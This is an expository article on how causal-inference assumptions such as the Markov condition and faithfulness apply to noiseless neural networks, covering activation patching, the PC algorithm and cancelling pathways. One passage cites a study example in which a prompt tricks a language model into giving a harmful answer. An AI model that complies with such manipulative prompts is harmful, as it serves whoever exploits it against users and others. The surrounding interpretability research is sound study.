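# Causal inference assumptions in deterministic neural networks

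## A neural network as a causal model without noise

Causal inference is the branch of statistics and computer science that studies cause and effect, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure and by how much, or which of two correlated quantities influences the other. Its methods come from medicine, economics and similar fields, where the data are noisy and researchers can observe a system but seldom manipulate it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained neural networks, have borrowed these methods to find which parts of a network produce a given behaviour. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) trace the first signs of this borrowing to 2017 and 2018, and its wider spread to a 2020 method that scored neurons and attention heads by their causal effect.

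A trained neural network is an unusual subject for causal inference because its computation contains no noise, and anyone with the weights can read and overwrite any internal value and rerun the computation at will. Some standard assumptions of causal inference hold exactly in such a system, and others fail outright.

### Causal models, graphs and interventions

A structural causal model has exogenous variables U, whose values come from outside the model with some probability distribution P(u), and endogenous variables V, each computed by a deterministic function of its parents and of exogenous variables. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a study of language models, uses this standard definition. The values of U therefore determine the values of V.

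A simple causal model might have three variables, air pressure P, a barometer reading B and a storm S. The reading is the pressure plus an error in the needle, and a storm occurs when the pressure plus a local disturbance falls below a threshold. The needle error and the disturbance are exogenous, and in this setting people usually call them noise. The causal graph has an arrow from each variable to each variable whose function uses it, so here P → B and P → S.

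An intervention, written do(V = v), replaces the function that computes V with the constant v and leaves every other function unchanged. Holding the barometer needle at "low" by hand is do(B = low). B is not an input to the storm's function, so the intervention does not change the weather, although an observed low reading is good evidence of a storm. Galles and Pearl (1997), in *Axioms of causal relevance*, make the same distinction between two kinds of irrelevance. In the first, changing X does not affect Y once Z is held constant. In the second, learning X does not alter belief about Y once Z is known. The barometer example shows that the first can hold when the second does not.

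A graph also implies facts about data, and d-separation is the rule for deriving them. We can add a cancelled flight C to the example, with two possible causes, the storm and a strike K. Three patterns then cover every path in the graph.

- In a chain such as P → S → C, the end points are dependent, and conditioning on the middle variable blocks the path. For someone who knows whether there was a storm, the pressure has nothing to add about the flight.
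- In a fork such as B ← P → S, the same holds: the barometer predicts the storm until the pressure is known.
- In a collider such as S → C ← K, the path starts out blocked, and conditioning on the middle variable (or on anything it influences) opens it. Storms and strikes are unrelated, but a passenger whose flight is off and who learns that nobody is on strike should expect bad weather.

Two variables are d-separated by a set of others if that set blocks every path between them. D-separation always implies independence in the data under the causal Markov condition, the assumption that each variable, given its parents, is statistically independent of everything it does not influence. For instance, the barometer reading is independent of the storm given the pressure. The condition holds in any model that has no feedback loops and whose noise terms are independent of each other.

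### The network as a model

A feedforward network fits this definition with almost no adjustment. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) represents a small one as H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2), where X is the input, H1 and H2 are hidden activations (the values the network computes between input and output) and Y is the output. The input is the only exogenous variable. A given input and intervention fully determine the activations and the output.

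The functions determine the graph. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) adopts a definition in which one variable is a parent of another if, with all other variables held at some setting, changing the first changes the result of the second's function. In a neural network, the parents can be calculated from the weights. If a neuron's weight on an earlier neuron is zero, the graph has no arrow from the earlier neuron to the later one.

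The causal Markov condition also holds, though trivially, if we treat the whole input as a single variable. Each activation is constant given its parents, and a constant is independent of every variable. This is true for any training data and any prompts.

The running example is a very small network called the "two-copy network". Its input X is a fair coin flip (0 or 1), both hidden units copy the input (H1 := X and H2 := X), and the output is Y := H1 OR H2. Without intervention, the top two rows of the following table each occur with probability one half. The other two rows occur only under an intervention.

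| Run | X | H1 | H2 | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heads, with do(H1 = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tails, with do(H1 = 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

### The parts of a transformer

Most interpretability experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, give its components in equations. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector. That vector starts the residual stream, a running sum at each token position to which every later component adds its output. Leaving normalisation aside, one layer takes the stream h through two steps:

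h′ = h + Attn(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Attn is the sum of several attention heads that work in parallel and move information between positions. A head computes a query vector for the current position, and a key and a value vector for the current position and each earlier one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the vectors' dimension, and converts the results into weights that add up to one. Its output is the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by an output matrix. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that usually makes it much longer, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return it to its original length.

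At the end, another matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token. Since every component only adds to the stream, the final vector is the initial embedding plus the outputs of all heads and MLPs, so one might be inclined to credit each component with its own share of the logits.

Layer normalisation complicates this sum because it rescales the stream before a component uses it. The variant that McGrath and colleagues studied divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies the result by learned gains. The components' contributions add up only as long as this divisor stays fixed. Overwriting one head's output changes the divisor, which slightly changes every other component's contribution.

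The experimenter also has to choose the variables. A node in the graph can be a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or a direction in activation space, and the architecture does not determine which is right.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with something uninformative. Common replacements are a vector of zeros, the component's average output over many prompts, and its output on an unrelated prompt (resample ablation). The choice affects the result. McGrath and colleagues found resample ablation noisy enough that they averaged over 15 alternative prompts.

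In activation patching, the experimenter overwrites an internal activation in one run with its value from another run and observes the output. The two runs use prompts that differ only in the respect under study, such as a clean prompt "The capital of France is" and a corrupted prompt "The capital of Italy is". The experimenter runs both and stores the activations. A third run repeats one of the prompts with a single activation copied in from the other. Noising patches a corrupted activation into the clean run, and denoising patches a clean activation into the corrupted run. In the notation above, both are interventions do(H = h), where h is the value H took on the other prompt.

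For denoising, researchers often report how much of the clean behaviour comes back. Asiaee writes this as

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

cut off at 0 and 1, where each term is a score such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If that difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted one and 1 after the patch, recovery is 3/6, or one half. In the two-copy network, copying H1 from the heads run into the tails run gives full recovery, as the last row of the table shows.

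### What the standard methods are for

Outside a computer, most of these experiments are impossible. Nobody can assign people to smoke for thirty years, or rerun an economy with a different interest rate. The standard methods therefore try to learn from data that nature has already produced. Some estimate the size of an effect when the graph is at least partly known; others try to recover the graph itself from the pattern of dependence and independence among the variables. In both cases the work rests on identification, which means showing that the available evidence and some stated assumptions together fix the causal quantity. *A Primer on Deep Learning for Causal Inference* (2021) lists several of the usual assumptions for effect estimation, and graph discovery adds its own:

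- The causal Markov condition: given its parents, each variable is independent of everything that it does not influence.
- Causal faithfulness: the data show no independence beyond those the causal graph implies.
- Independent noise: each variable has an outside disturbance of its own, unrelated to the others.
- Conditional ignorability: no unmeasured factor affects both the treatment and the outcome.
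- Consistency: the outcome seen in a treated unit is the outcome that the treatment would produce in it.
- Overlap, or positivity: every combination of values being compared has a non-zero probability of occurring.
- Modularity: intervening on one variable leaves the functions that compute the others unchanged.

Not every method needs all seven assumptions. A randomised trial, for example, does not need causal faithfulness, and it satisfies ignorability by design because it assigns treatment at random.

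### What a network makes easier

McGrath and colleagues describe causal analysis of a network as "almost the opposite" of the usual kind. Experimenters know the causal model down to the individual parameter, can chain as many interventions as they like, and can observe all variables at once. However, the model has billions of parameters, and few of its variables have an obvious meaning. Geiger and colleagues similarly write that, in an obvious sense, the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model are already known. The remaining task is to find a shorter description that a person can follow and that is still true of the network.

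The biggest gain is being able to measure effects in individual cases. When a patient takes a drug, no one can observe what would have happened to the same patient without it. The statistician Paul Holland named this the "fundamental problem of causal inference" in 1986. Statisticians compare groups instead, which tells them only about average effects. A deterministic network doesn't have this problem, because an experimenter can run a prompt, run it again with do(H = h), and subtract one output from the other. The difference is the effect of that intervention on that prompt, so no control group or estimation is needed.

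In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims by Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals about a single case. They hold that claims about what a model would have output on the same prompt under an unobserved intervention "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". This seems too pessimistic for raw activations, because a researcher can run the intervention in one more forward pass and observe the output. In their own example, a prompt tricked a model into giving a harmful answer. They accept that if some replacement activation would have made the model refuse, then that counterfactual is established for that forward pass.

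Their doubt has more force when the claim concerns a concept. Testing "Had the model recognised this request as harmful, it would have refused" requires knowing which change to which activations counts as recognising harm, and the weights alone do not provide that information.

The counterfactual can also be posed in more than one way. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) reserves the word "intervention" for manipulations that test an unknown causal model. Its counterfactual ablations instead change a neuron's value by changing the input and running the unchanged network. Patching sets the neuron directly and keeps the input fixed. The two procedures can give different answers because changing the input usually changes other neurons too.

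The rules of intervention also hold exactly. In *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals*, David Galles and Judea Pearl studied two properties that any structural model satisfies. Effectiveness means that after do(X = x), X has the value x, whatever else the experimenter sets at the same time. Composition means that forcing a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing. If W takes the value w under do(X = x), then every other variable Y has the same value under do(X = x, W = w) as under do(X = x) alone.

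Galles and Pearl proved that for models without feedback these properties are sound and complete, so every valid statement about such counterfactuals follows from them. *Team semantics for interventionist counterfactuals and causal dependence* (2017) notes that the full system also needs axioms of definiteness and uniqueness, and that the proof covers only variables with finitely many possible values. A feedforward network meets both conditions, because each activation has exactly one value for each input and a number stored in 16 or 32 bits can take only finitely many values.

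By composition, patching an activation with its own value from the same run should leave the output exactly as it was. In the two-copy network with X = 1, for example, do(H1 = 1) leaves Y at 1. McGrath and colleagues use this property to show that their ablation score equals the layer's total effect, as causal inference defines it. Composition also provides a good test of patching code, because if a self-patch changes the output, either the code has a bug or the two runs did their arithmetic differently.

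### Three meanings of faithfulness

The word "faithfulness" has three unrelated uses across causal inference and interpretability.

Causal faithfulness, listed above, is the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the causal graph implies. It relates a probability distribution to a graph and does not concern explanations.

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges carry information between them. Circuit faithfulness is a score that measures how much of the model's behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

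The remaining use of "faithful" concerns whether an explanation matches the reasoning it is meant to describe. Geiger and colleagues ask when a simple algorithm accurately describes what a network does internally. They take the phrase "faithful interpretation" from earlier work by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. Other researchers apply the word to the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. If the model takes its answer from a hint in the prompt and then writes a page of algebra, the algebra is an unfaithful explanation even if every line is correct.

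In the two-copy network, a circuit can have perfect circuit faithfulness even though the distribution of the network's natural runs violates causal faithfulness. If the proposed circuit is X → H1 → Y and H2 is ablated by setting it to 0, the output still equals the coin every time. Yet "the network computes Y from H1" is a poor account of a network that has two equal routes. The natural runs violate causal faithfulness because, once H2 is known, H1 provides no further information about Y.

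### Where randomness remains

A chatbot's answers to the same question vary mostly because of token sampling. The forward pass, one run of the network from input to logits, yields a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random. The draw happens after the network has finished, so the causal model can treat it as a further exogenous variable that affects the choice of token but nothing before it. At a temperature of zero, the software skips the draw and always picks the most likely token.

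Answers still vary at temperature zero because computers round after each addition, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models in twelve configurations that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy across the configurations on a set of competition mathematics problems was 9 percentage points in the 16-bit format bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

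They attribute the changing order of additions to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip, which would make it a matter of chance. Horace He disputes this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article for the AI company Thinking Machines. He argues that a language model's forward pass gives identical bits when the same batch of requests runs twice. The order changes because servers group requests that arrive together, a technique that *LLM-42* (2026) calls dynamic batching, and the software chooses the order based on the size of the group. A user's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the server.

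In He's test, 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different versions, which first differed at the 103rd token. When the operations were rewritten to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

More recent measurements support He. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran each sequence twice on its own as a control, and no token changed in any valid run. Moving the same sequences from a batch of one to a batch of 32 changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps in a small model. All 62 were near-ties, where the two leading logits were less than 0.05 apart. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical statistics, which suggests that the software used one order of additions for all three. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty conclude that the disturbance is a small set of arithmetic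 paths and that "noise" is a loose term for it.

Researchers can easily control for rounding differences in a patching experiment by running the clean, corrupted and patched versions on the same hardware and in batches of the same shape. If they compute the clean baseline one prompt at a time and the patched runs 32 at a time, a self-patch may appear to change the output, and small real effects will be hard to tell from rounding.

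Formally, the arithmetic path is another exogenous variable alongside the input, and the network is deterministic given both. Standard causal inference relies on independent noise that disturbs each variable separately. The arithmetic path does not supply this, because a change of batch size can alter the rounding in every layer at once.

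## Why statistical independence stops revealing structure

Causal discovery is the attempt to recover a causal graph from recorded data. Constraint-based methods start with the independences in the data and use d-separation to infer which graphs could have produced them. In a network without noise, the recorded activations have many independences that the graph does not imply, so these methods delete arrows that exist in the network.

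### Reading a graph from independences

The best-known constraint-based method is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Colombo and Maathuis (2012), in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, describe its steps:

1. Join every pair of variables with an undirected edge.
2. Delete the edge between any two variables that are independent. Then do the same for pairs that are independent given one other variable, then given two, and so on, drawing the conditioning variables from the current neighbours of either member of the pair. Record which set separated each pair.
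3. Look for variables joined in a row, A – B – C, where no edge joins A and C. If the set that separated A from C does not contain B, then B is a collider, so point both edges at B.
4. Orient any remaining edge whose other direction would create a new collider or a loop.

The storm example has five variables (barometer B, pressure P, storm S, cancelled flight C and strike K) and so ten possible edges. The strike is independent of the pressure, the barometer and the storm, which removes three edges in the first round. In the second round, the barometer is independent of both the storm and the flight given the pressure, and the pressure is independent of the flight given the storm, which removes three more. The four remaining edges are correct: B – P – S – C – K. The storm and the strike were independent without conditioning on the flight, so the flight is a collider, S → C ← K. The other two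 edges stay undirected because B ← P → S, B → P → S and B ← P ← S all imply the same independences. In general, the algorithm returns a class of graphs that independence tests cannot distinguish.

The algorithm deletes an edge after finding a single independence, and no later step restores it. This deletion relies on causal faithfulness, the assumption that independence in the data implies separation in the graph. The causal Markov condition gives only the converse, that separation in the graph implies independence in the data. If causal faithfulness holds and the tests make no errors, the algorithm provably returns the right class of graphs. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) lists several ways faithfulness can fail, including pathways that cancel and deterministic functions.

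### A cause that looks irrelevant

Take the chain X → Y → Z, where Y = f(X) without noise and Z has some noise of its own. For any x and z that can occur together,

P(Y = y | X = x, Z = z) = 1 if y = f(x), and 0 otherwise.

The value z does not appear on the right-hand side, so Y is independent of Z given X. But Y causes Z, so an arrow joins them and no set of variables d-separates them.

*On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives body mass index, which is weight divided by height squared, as an everyday example of a deterministic relation. Suppose a clinic uses this index, with some discretion, to decide which patients to refer to a specialist. If you already know a patient's weight and height, the index doesn't help you predict the referral, even though the doctor used it to decide.

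The PC algorithm deletes two edges from this chain, as Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023) explain in an appendix to *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*. It correctly deletes X – Z, because X is independent of Z given Y, but it also wrongly deletes Y – Z. This leaves Z unconnected, although the first round of tests found that it depends on both X and Y.

Determinism can also create an extra independence between variables that no arrow joins. Suppose the index also sets an insurance premium. In the graph, only conditioning on the index separates the referral from the premium, but in the data, conditioning on both weight and height also makes them independent, because weight and height fix the index. Li and colleagues report Clark Glymour's result that determinism breaks causal faithfulness only in these two ways.

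In a deterministic neural network, the input determines every activation, so any two activations are independent given the input, whether or not one feeds into the other. In a transformer, the residual stream after any layer, taken across all token positions, likewise determines everything that later layers compute.

### The PC algorithm on the two-copy network

The two-copy network has four arrows (X → H1, X → H2, H1 → Y and H2 → Y), and on natural runs all four variables are equal. In the first round, every pair is perfectly correlated, so all six candidate edges remain. In the second round, conditioning on any one variable makes the other three constant and therefore independent, so every test favours deleting an edge.

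Which edges remain depends on the version of the algorithm. The original version updates its lists of neighbours after each deletion and can condition only on current neighbours. Once neither end of an edge has another neighbour, there is nothing left to condition on, so the edge stays. Colombo and Maathuis proposed PC-stable, which updates these lists only at the start of each round.

| Version | Order | Edges left |
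|---|---|---|
| PC-stable | any | none |
| Original | variables listed as X, H1, H2, Y | H2 – Y (real) |
| Original | variables listed as X, Y, H1, H2 | H1 – H2 (not real) |
| Original | pairs tested as X–Y, H1–H2, X–H2, H1–Y | X – H1 and H2 – Y (both real) |

When the original version processes the variables in a fixed order, as standard software does, the surviving edge always joins the last two variables in that order, so it carries no information about the network.

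Variable order is also a known problem with noisy data. Colombo and Maathuis ran the original algorithm on the activity of 5,361 yeast genes, using 25 random orderings. Each run produced roughly 5,000 edges. About 1,500 edges appeared under every ordering, while about 2,000 appeared under at most half of them. *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2016) notes that PC-stable removes this dependence for the undirected graph but requires more tests. Test errors caused the problem in the yeast data, and Colombo and Maathuis write that with perfect information every ordering gives the same output. That guarantee relies on causal faithfulness. In the two-copy network, the output depends on the order even though every test gives the right answer.

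### Why no graph fits

No graph matches the independences of the two-copy network, so a better search algorithm would not help. A matching graph could not have any edges, because each pair of variables is independent given a third. But a graph with no edges would imply that all four variables are independent, when in fact they are perfectly correlated.

Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored Space Models*, show that the problem needs neither exact copies nor a complete absence of noise. Let X be a vector of numbers, let Y be their mean, and let Z = Y + N, where N is independent noise. Three facts hold:

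- Z is independent of X given Y, because the vector affects Z only through its mean.
- Z is independent of Y given X, because the vector fixes the mean.
- Z is not independent of X and Y taken together.

Suppose a graph satisfied both the causal Markov condition and causal faithfulness. Causal faithfulness would imply that the first two facts are d-separations in that graph. D-separation has the intersection property: if Y d-separates Z from X, and X d-separates Z from Y, then Z is d-separated from both without conditioning on anything. The causal Markov condition would then imply that Z is independent of X and Y together, which contradicts the third fact. So no graph satisfies both conditions.

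We can prove by contradiction that d-separation has this property. Suppose an open path leads from Z to X or Y and reaches one of them first, say Y. X is not on the stretch from Z to Y, so conditioning on X cannot block it. This contradicts the assumption that X separates Z from Y.

A probability distribution is guaranteed to have the intersection property only when every combination of values has a non-zero probability. This condition is in effect the overlap assumption, and a deterministic relation always breaks it. For example, a vector with a mean of 3 never occurs with Y = 5, and in the two-copy network 14 of the 16 combinations of values never occur on natural runs.

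Interpretability researchers often work with variables like Y, such as the average of an activation over all positions or the projection of the residual stream onto one direction. In *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation*, Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025) recommend treating a whole vector as one variable, for applications such as climate data. This avoids tests among the entries of a single vector, but it does not remove the contradiction, because X in the example is already a single vector-valued variable.

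### Repairs when the graph is known

One repair keeps the graph but changes the rule for reading it. In 1990, Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl introduced this rule, D-separation (with a capital D), for graphs in which some variables are deterministic functions of their parents. The user first adds to the conditioning set every deterministic variable whose parents are all in it, repeats this until none are left to add, and then looks for blocked paths. In the insurance example, conditioning on weight and height adds the index, which blocks the path between the referral and the premium.

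Researchers disagree about whether D-separation also covers the chain, where Y is independent of Z given X. Günther and colleagues present it as the criterion for such cases, but Garrabrant and colleagues use this independence as a counterexample. The disagreement seems to be about how the rule treats end points. Y is at the end of the path Y → Z, not in the middle, so adding it to the conditioning set does not block the path unless the rule also treats any variable with a fixed value as separated from everything else.

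D-separation also uses only the fact that a variable is some function of its parents, not which function. In the two-copy network, H1 determines X because copying is invertible, so X and Y are independent given H1. D-separation misses this independence because it does not take invertibility into account.

Determinism can help when the causal graph is already known. Chen and Darwiche (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, show that knowing which variables are functions of their parents can make an otherwise unidentifiable effect identifiable, even if the functions are unknown. This knowledge can also reduce the number of variables a study has to measure.

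### Repairs for discovering the graph

Other repairs weaken the assumption of causal faithfulness. Marx and colleagues consider two fair coins and a variable that records, with occasional errors, whether they differ. This variable is independent of each coin separately but depends on the two together. Their weaker assumption, 2-adjacency faithfulness, allows for dependences that appear only when an algorithm considers two variables jointly. They leave deterministic relations to other work. In the two-copy network, considering pairs does not help, because conditioning on any one variable fixes all the others.

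Another approach is to choose the graph with the fewest edges among those that satisfy the causal Markov condition. Li and colleagues prove that, given some technical conditions, an exhaustive search for the best-scoring graph finds the true class exactly when no other class that satisfies the Markov condition has as few edges. They describe the assumptions as "rather mild". With weight and height as separate variables, the clinic example meets the main condition because the referral needs only one edge from the index, instead of two from weight and height. The search therefore keeps the edge that the PC algorithm deletes.

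The simple chain does not meet it. X – Y – Z and Y – X – Z both have two edges and fit the data, so the search cannot determine whether Y causes Z or X causes both Y and Z. The two-copy network is worse, because its true graph has four edges and three are enough to fit the data. There are 16 ways to join four variables into a tree, and each satisfies the causal Markov condition if its arrows lead away from a single root. Each tree also omits at least one real arrow.

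Exhaustive search is also feasible only for small graphs. Li and colleagues propose a faster algorithm, DGES, which first finds the smallest groups of variables related by a deterministic function. It then runs a greedy search that ignores any conditional independence between two variables if the conditioning variables determine one of them. Finally, it searches exhaustively within the deterministic groups and their neighbours to remove surplus edges. In a neural network every activation belongs to such a group, so this slow last step would have to cover the whole network.

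*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews earlier algorithms. Scheines and colleagues (1996) removed all deterministic variables and recovered the graph of the rest, but in a neural network this would leave only the input. Lemeire and colleagues (2012) added tests for "information equivalence", which means that two variables are equally useful for predicting a third. All four variables of the two-copy network are equivalent in this way, so such a test can detect that there is a problem but cannot identify which causal arrows are real.

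### Factored space models

Garrabrant and colleagues replace the graph with a factored space model, which treats every variable as a function of independent sources of randomness called factors. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories do not overlap.

Conditioning on Z = z can make the factors depend on each other. If two coins are known to match, for instance, the history of the first coin includes both coins. The definition of a history given z therefore requires that the factors in it place no restriction on the factors outside it. X and Y are structurally independent given Z if their histories given z are disjoint for every value z.

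Their main theorem is that two variables are structurally independent given a third exactly when they are independent given it in every distribution that keeps the factors independent. This excludes accidental independences, which hold only for particular probabilities. For example, when two coins are fair, the first coin is independent of whether the two differ, but not if the second coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time. These two variables are not structurally independent because both of their histories include the first coin.

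Structural independence does not have the intersection property, so it can represent the vector, its mean and the noisy effect Z. Given the vector, the mean is constant and has an empty history, so it is independent of Z. Given the mean, the vector depends only on its own factors and Z depends only on the noise, so the vector and Z are independent. Without conditioning, Z and the vector share factors, so they are dependent.

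In a factored space model, the two-copy network has one factor, the coin. All four variables have the coin as their history, so they are all dependent. Given any one of them, the others are constant and have empty histories, so they are independent. The model matches every independence in the data, which no graph can do. However, it doesn't show which component feeds which, because it orders variables by whether one history contains another, and X, H1, H2 and Y all have the same history. Factored space models show which variables share a source of randomness, which in a deterministic network is much less informative than the wiring.

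### Causal discovery on recorded activations

Some researchers have nevertheless tried to learn graphs from recorded activations. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) introduce CircuitLasso in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. The method uses linear regression to predict each component's activation from those of earlier components. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights pushes most of them to zero, and the remaining weights become the edges of the circuit.

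CircuitLasso got an average of 3.16 edges wrong per circuit on 17 tasks from InterpBench, a set of small transformers whose true circuits are known. About four fifths of its errors were missed edges. Two methods that approximate activation patching with gradients got 2.98 and 3.61 edges wrong. CircuitLasso took 16 seconds per task, while the other two took 49 and 34 seconds.

This result does not show that causal faithfulness holds, because the method does not depend on it. Yin and colleagues take the order of the components from the architecture, so they do not need data to determine the direction of an edge. They also do not rely on the theorems that guarantee recovery of a true graph. The error term in their equations is the gap between a linear formula and a nonlinear network, and they state that it is not noise. This gap probably helps, because it keeps activations from being exact linear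 copies of each other. The two-copy network has no such gap, so a regression that predicts Y from X, H1 and H2 can divide the same total weight among them in any proportion without changing the fit or the penalty.

The learned links can also reflect patterns in the text rather than the model's computation. Yin and colleagues applied CircuitLasso to features from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that express an activation vector as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. In the language model GPT-2 small, they found a plausible link from a "hunger/thirst" feature in layer 9 to an "ate/eat" feature in layer 10. They also found a link from "hunger/thirst" to a feature for words ending in "-self". They consider this second link spurious and attribute it to the two ideas appearing in the same sentences. They warn against reading the link weights as exact causal effects.

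In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) make a stronger causal claim on weaker evidence. They recorded 64 sparse autoencoder features at layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium and fitted a graph without loops for each of three reasoning datasets. Each graph had 226 to 260 arrows. To test the graphs, they compared the effect of removing features with many outgoing arrows to that of removing random features. The average ratio was 5.65, compared with 1.03 when both sets were random.

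However, they calculated these effects by setting a feature to zero in the fitted equations and never reran GPT-2 with the feature removed. A feature with many strong arrows has a large effect in those equations by construction. The arrows also cannot be steps in the model's computation, because all 64 features are read from the same layer and none is an input to another. The arrows may instead summarise which concepts tend to occur together in the prompts.

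### Testing an arrow by intervention

Yin and colleagues compare the PC algorithm to a 2023 method by Conmy and colleagues that also starts with a full graph and removes edges one at a time. Conmy's method removes an edge when patching it barely changes the output, so it does not use independence tests.

Interventions recover the structure of the two-copy network. With X and H2 held at 0, changing H1 from 0 to 1 changes Y from 0 to 1, so there is an arrow from H1 to Y. Changing X while H1 and H2 are held fixed leaves Y the same, so there is no arrow from X to Y. Changing H1 while X is held fixed leaves H2 the same, so there is no arrow from H1 to H2. None of these tests requires causal faithfulness, because the experimenter creates combinations of values that never occur in natural runs.

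This kind of discovery is rarely necessary for a real network. *The Tangled Web They Weave* points out that intervening on a single neuron reveals a link to every neuron downstream, which only reproduces the architecture. The failure of causal faithfulness therefore matters mainly to people who infer connections from recorded activations alone.

An intervention that changes nothing is weaker evidence than one that has an effect. If the experimenter holds H2 at 1 instead of 0, changing H1 leaves Y at 1, so that test alone would miss the real arrow from H1 to Y.

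## Pathways that cancel or stand in for each other

Interventions can also miss causes. On a heads run of the two-copy network, setting either hidden unit to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other unit still carries the coin's value. An experimenter who sets only one unit to 0 at a time will conclude that neither matters, even though setting both to 0 changes the output.

This is duplication, meaning either component is enough by itself. Cancellation can also hide a cause. Suppose the output is Y := H1 − H2 and the rest of the network stays the same. Both hidden units now affect Y, but their effects cancel, so Y is 0 on every natural run. The table compares the outputs of the two networks on a heads run.

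| Intervention | Y := H1 OR H2 | Y := H1 − H2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| do(H1 = 0) | 1 | −1 |
| do(H2 = 0) | 1 | 1 |
| do(H1 = 0, H2 = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| do(X = 0) | 0 | 0 |

Removing one component at a time reveals the cancelling pair and misses the duplicates. Removing both, or changing the input, does the opposite.

Cancellation can also hide the effect of a single component. If a unit adds 1 to the output directly, and a later unit reads it and subtracts 1, changing the earlier unit has no effect on the output. This can happen in many places in a transformer, because whatever a head writes to the residual stream goes both to the final logits and to every later layer.

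### Why exact cancellation is supposed to be rare

When pathways from X to Y cancel, X causes Y but the two are independent in the data, which violates causal faithfulness. The usual defence of the faithfulness assumption is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. *When Dependence Disappears*, a philosophy paper, retells a well-known example from 1976, in which birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, another risk factor.

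In a linear model, let a be the direct effect of the pill on thrombosis, b its effect on pregnancy, and c the effect of pregnancy on thrombosis. The total effect is a + bc, which is zero only if a = −bc. The combinations of a, b and c that satisfy this equation form a surface in three-dimensional space. A surface has no volume, so if the three numbers are drawn from a smooth distribution, the probability that they lie on it is zero.

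Meek (1995), in *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks*, proved the general result for discrete variables. Each independence that the graph does not imply corresponds to a polynomial equation in the model's parameters. Each equation's solutions have measure zero, and a finite graph has finitely many of these equations, so the violations together have measure zero. Meek credits the version for Gaussian variables to Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) extends the argument to distributions with no parametric form. It shows that every unfaithful distribution has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it, and that every faithful distribution has a neighbourhood of only faithful ones.

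These theorems guarantee little about a network without noise. Meek's parameters for discrete variables are conditional probabilities, and a deterministic function sets them all to 0 or 1. Deterministic models therefore lie in a set of measure zero, where the theorem guarantees nothing. A similar argument applies to a network's weights, however, since random weights would almost never make two routes cancel exactly.

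Pathways that nearly cancel can make a model nearly unfaithful. Brulé (2017), in *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships*, points out that nearly unfaithful models have non-zero measure and that a finite sample often cannot distinguish them from unfaithful ones. He also cites a result that the share of models within a fixed margin of some faithfulness violation approaches one exponentially fast as the number of variables grows.

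People can also build exact violations on purpose. In Brulé's example, a general sends a one-bit message through two lieutenants, one of whom is a traitor. The general gives both lieutenants the same random bit to send a 0, and opposite random bits to send a 1. Neither lieutenant can learn anything about the message from their own bit, but either can reverse the message by flipping that bit.

### Systems tuned to cancel

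Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, objects that something with measure zero is not necessarily rare in practice. Rational numbers have measure zero among the real numbers, but people encounter them constantly because they do not pick numbers at random from the number line. The parameters of a living system are not drawn uniformly at random either.

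Andersen's main example is sea slugs that live in estuaries, where salinity changes with the tides and seasons. The slugs can seal their outer tissue, and two ion pumps in their muscle cells together keep the internal balance steady. External salinity has several causal effects on the cell, but over the range in which the slugs live, internal salinity is independent of it. Slugs with poorly matched pumps died, so selection left a population with nearly balanced parameters. Because the balance holds over a range of conditions, a small change in the water does not reveal that the effects cancel.

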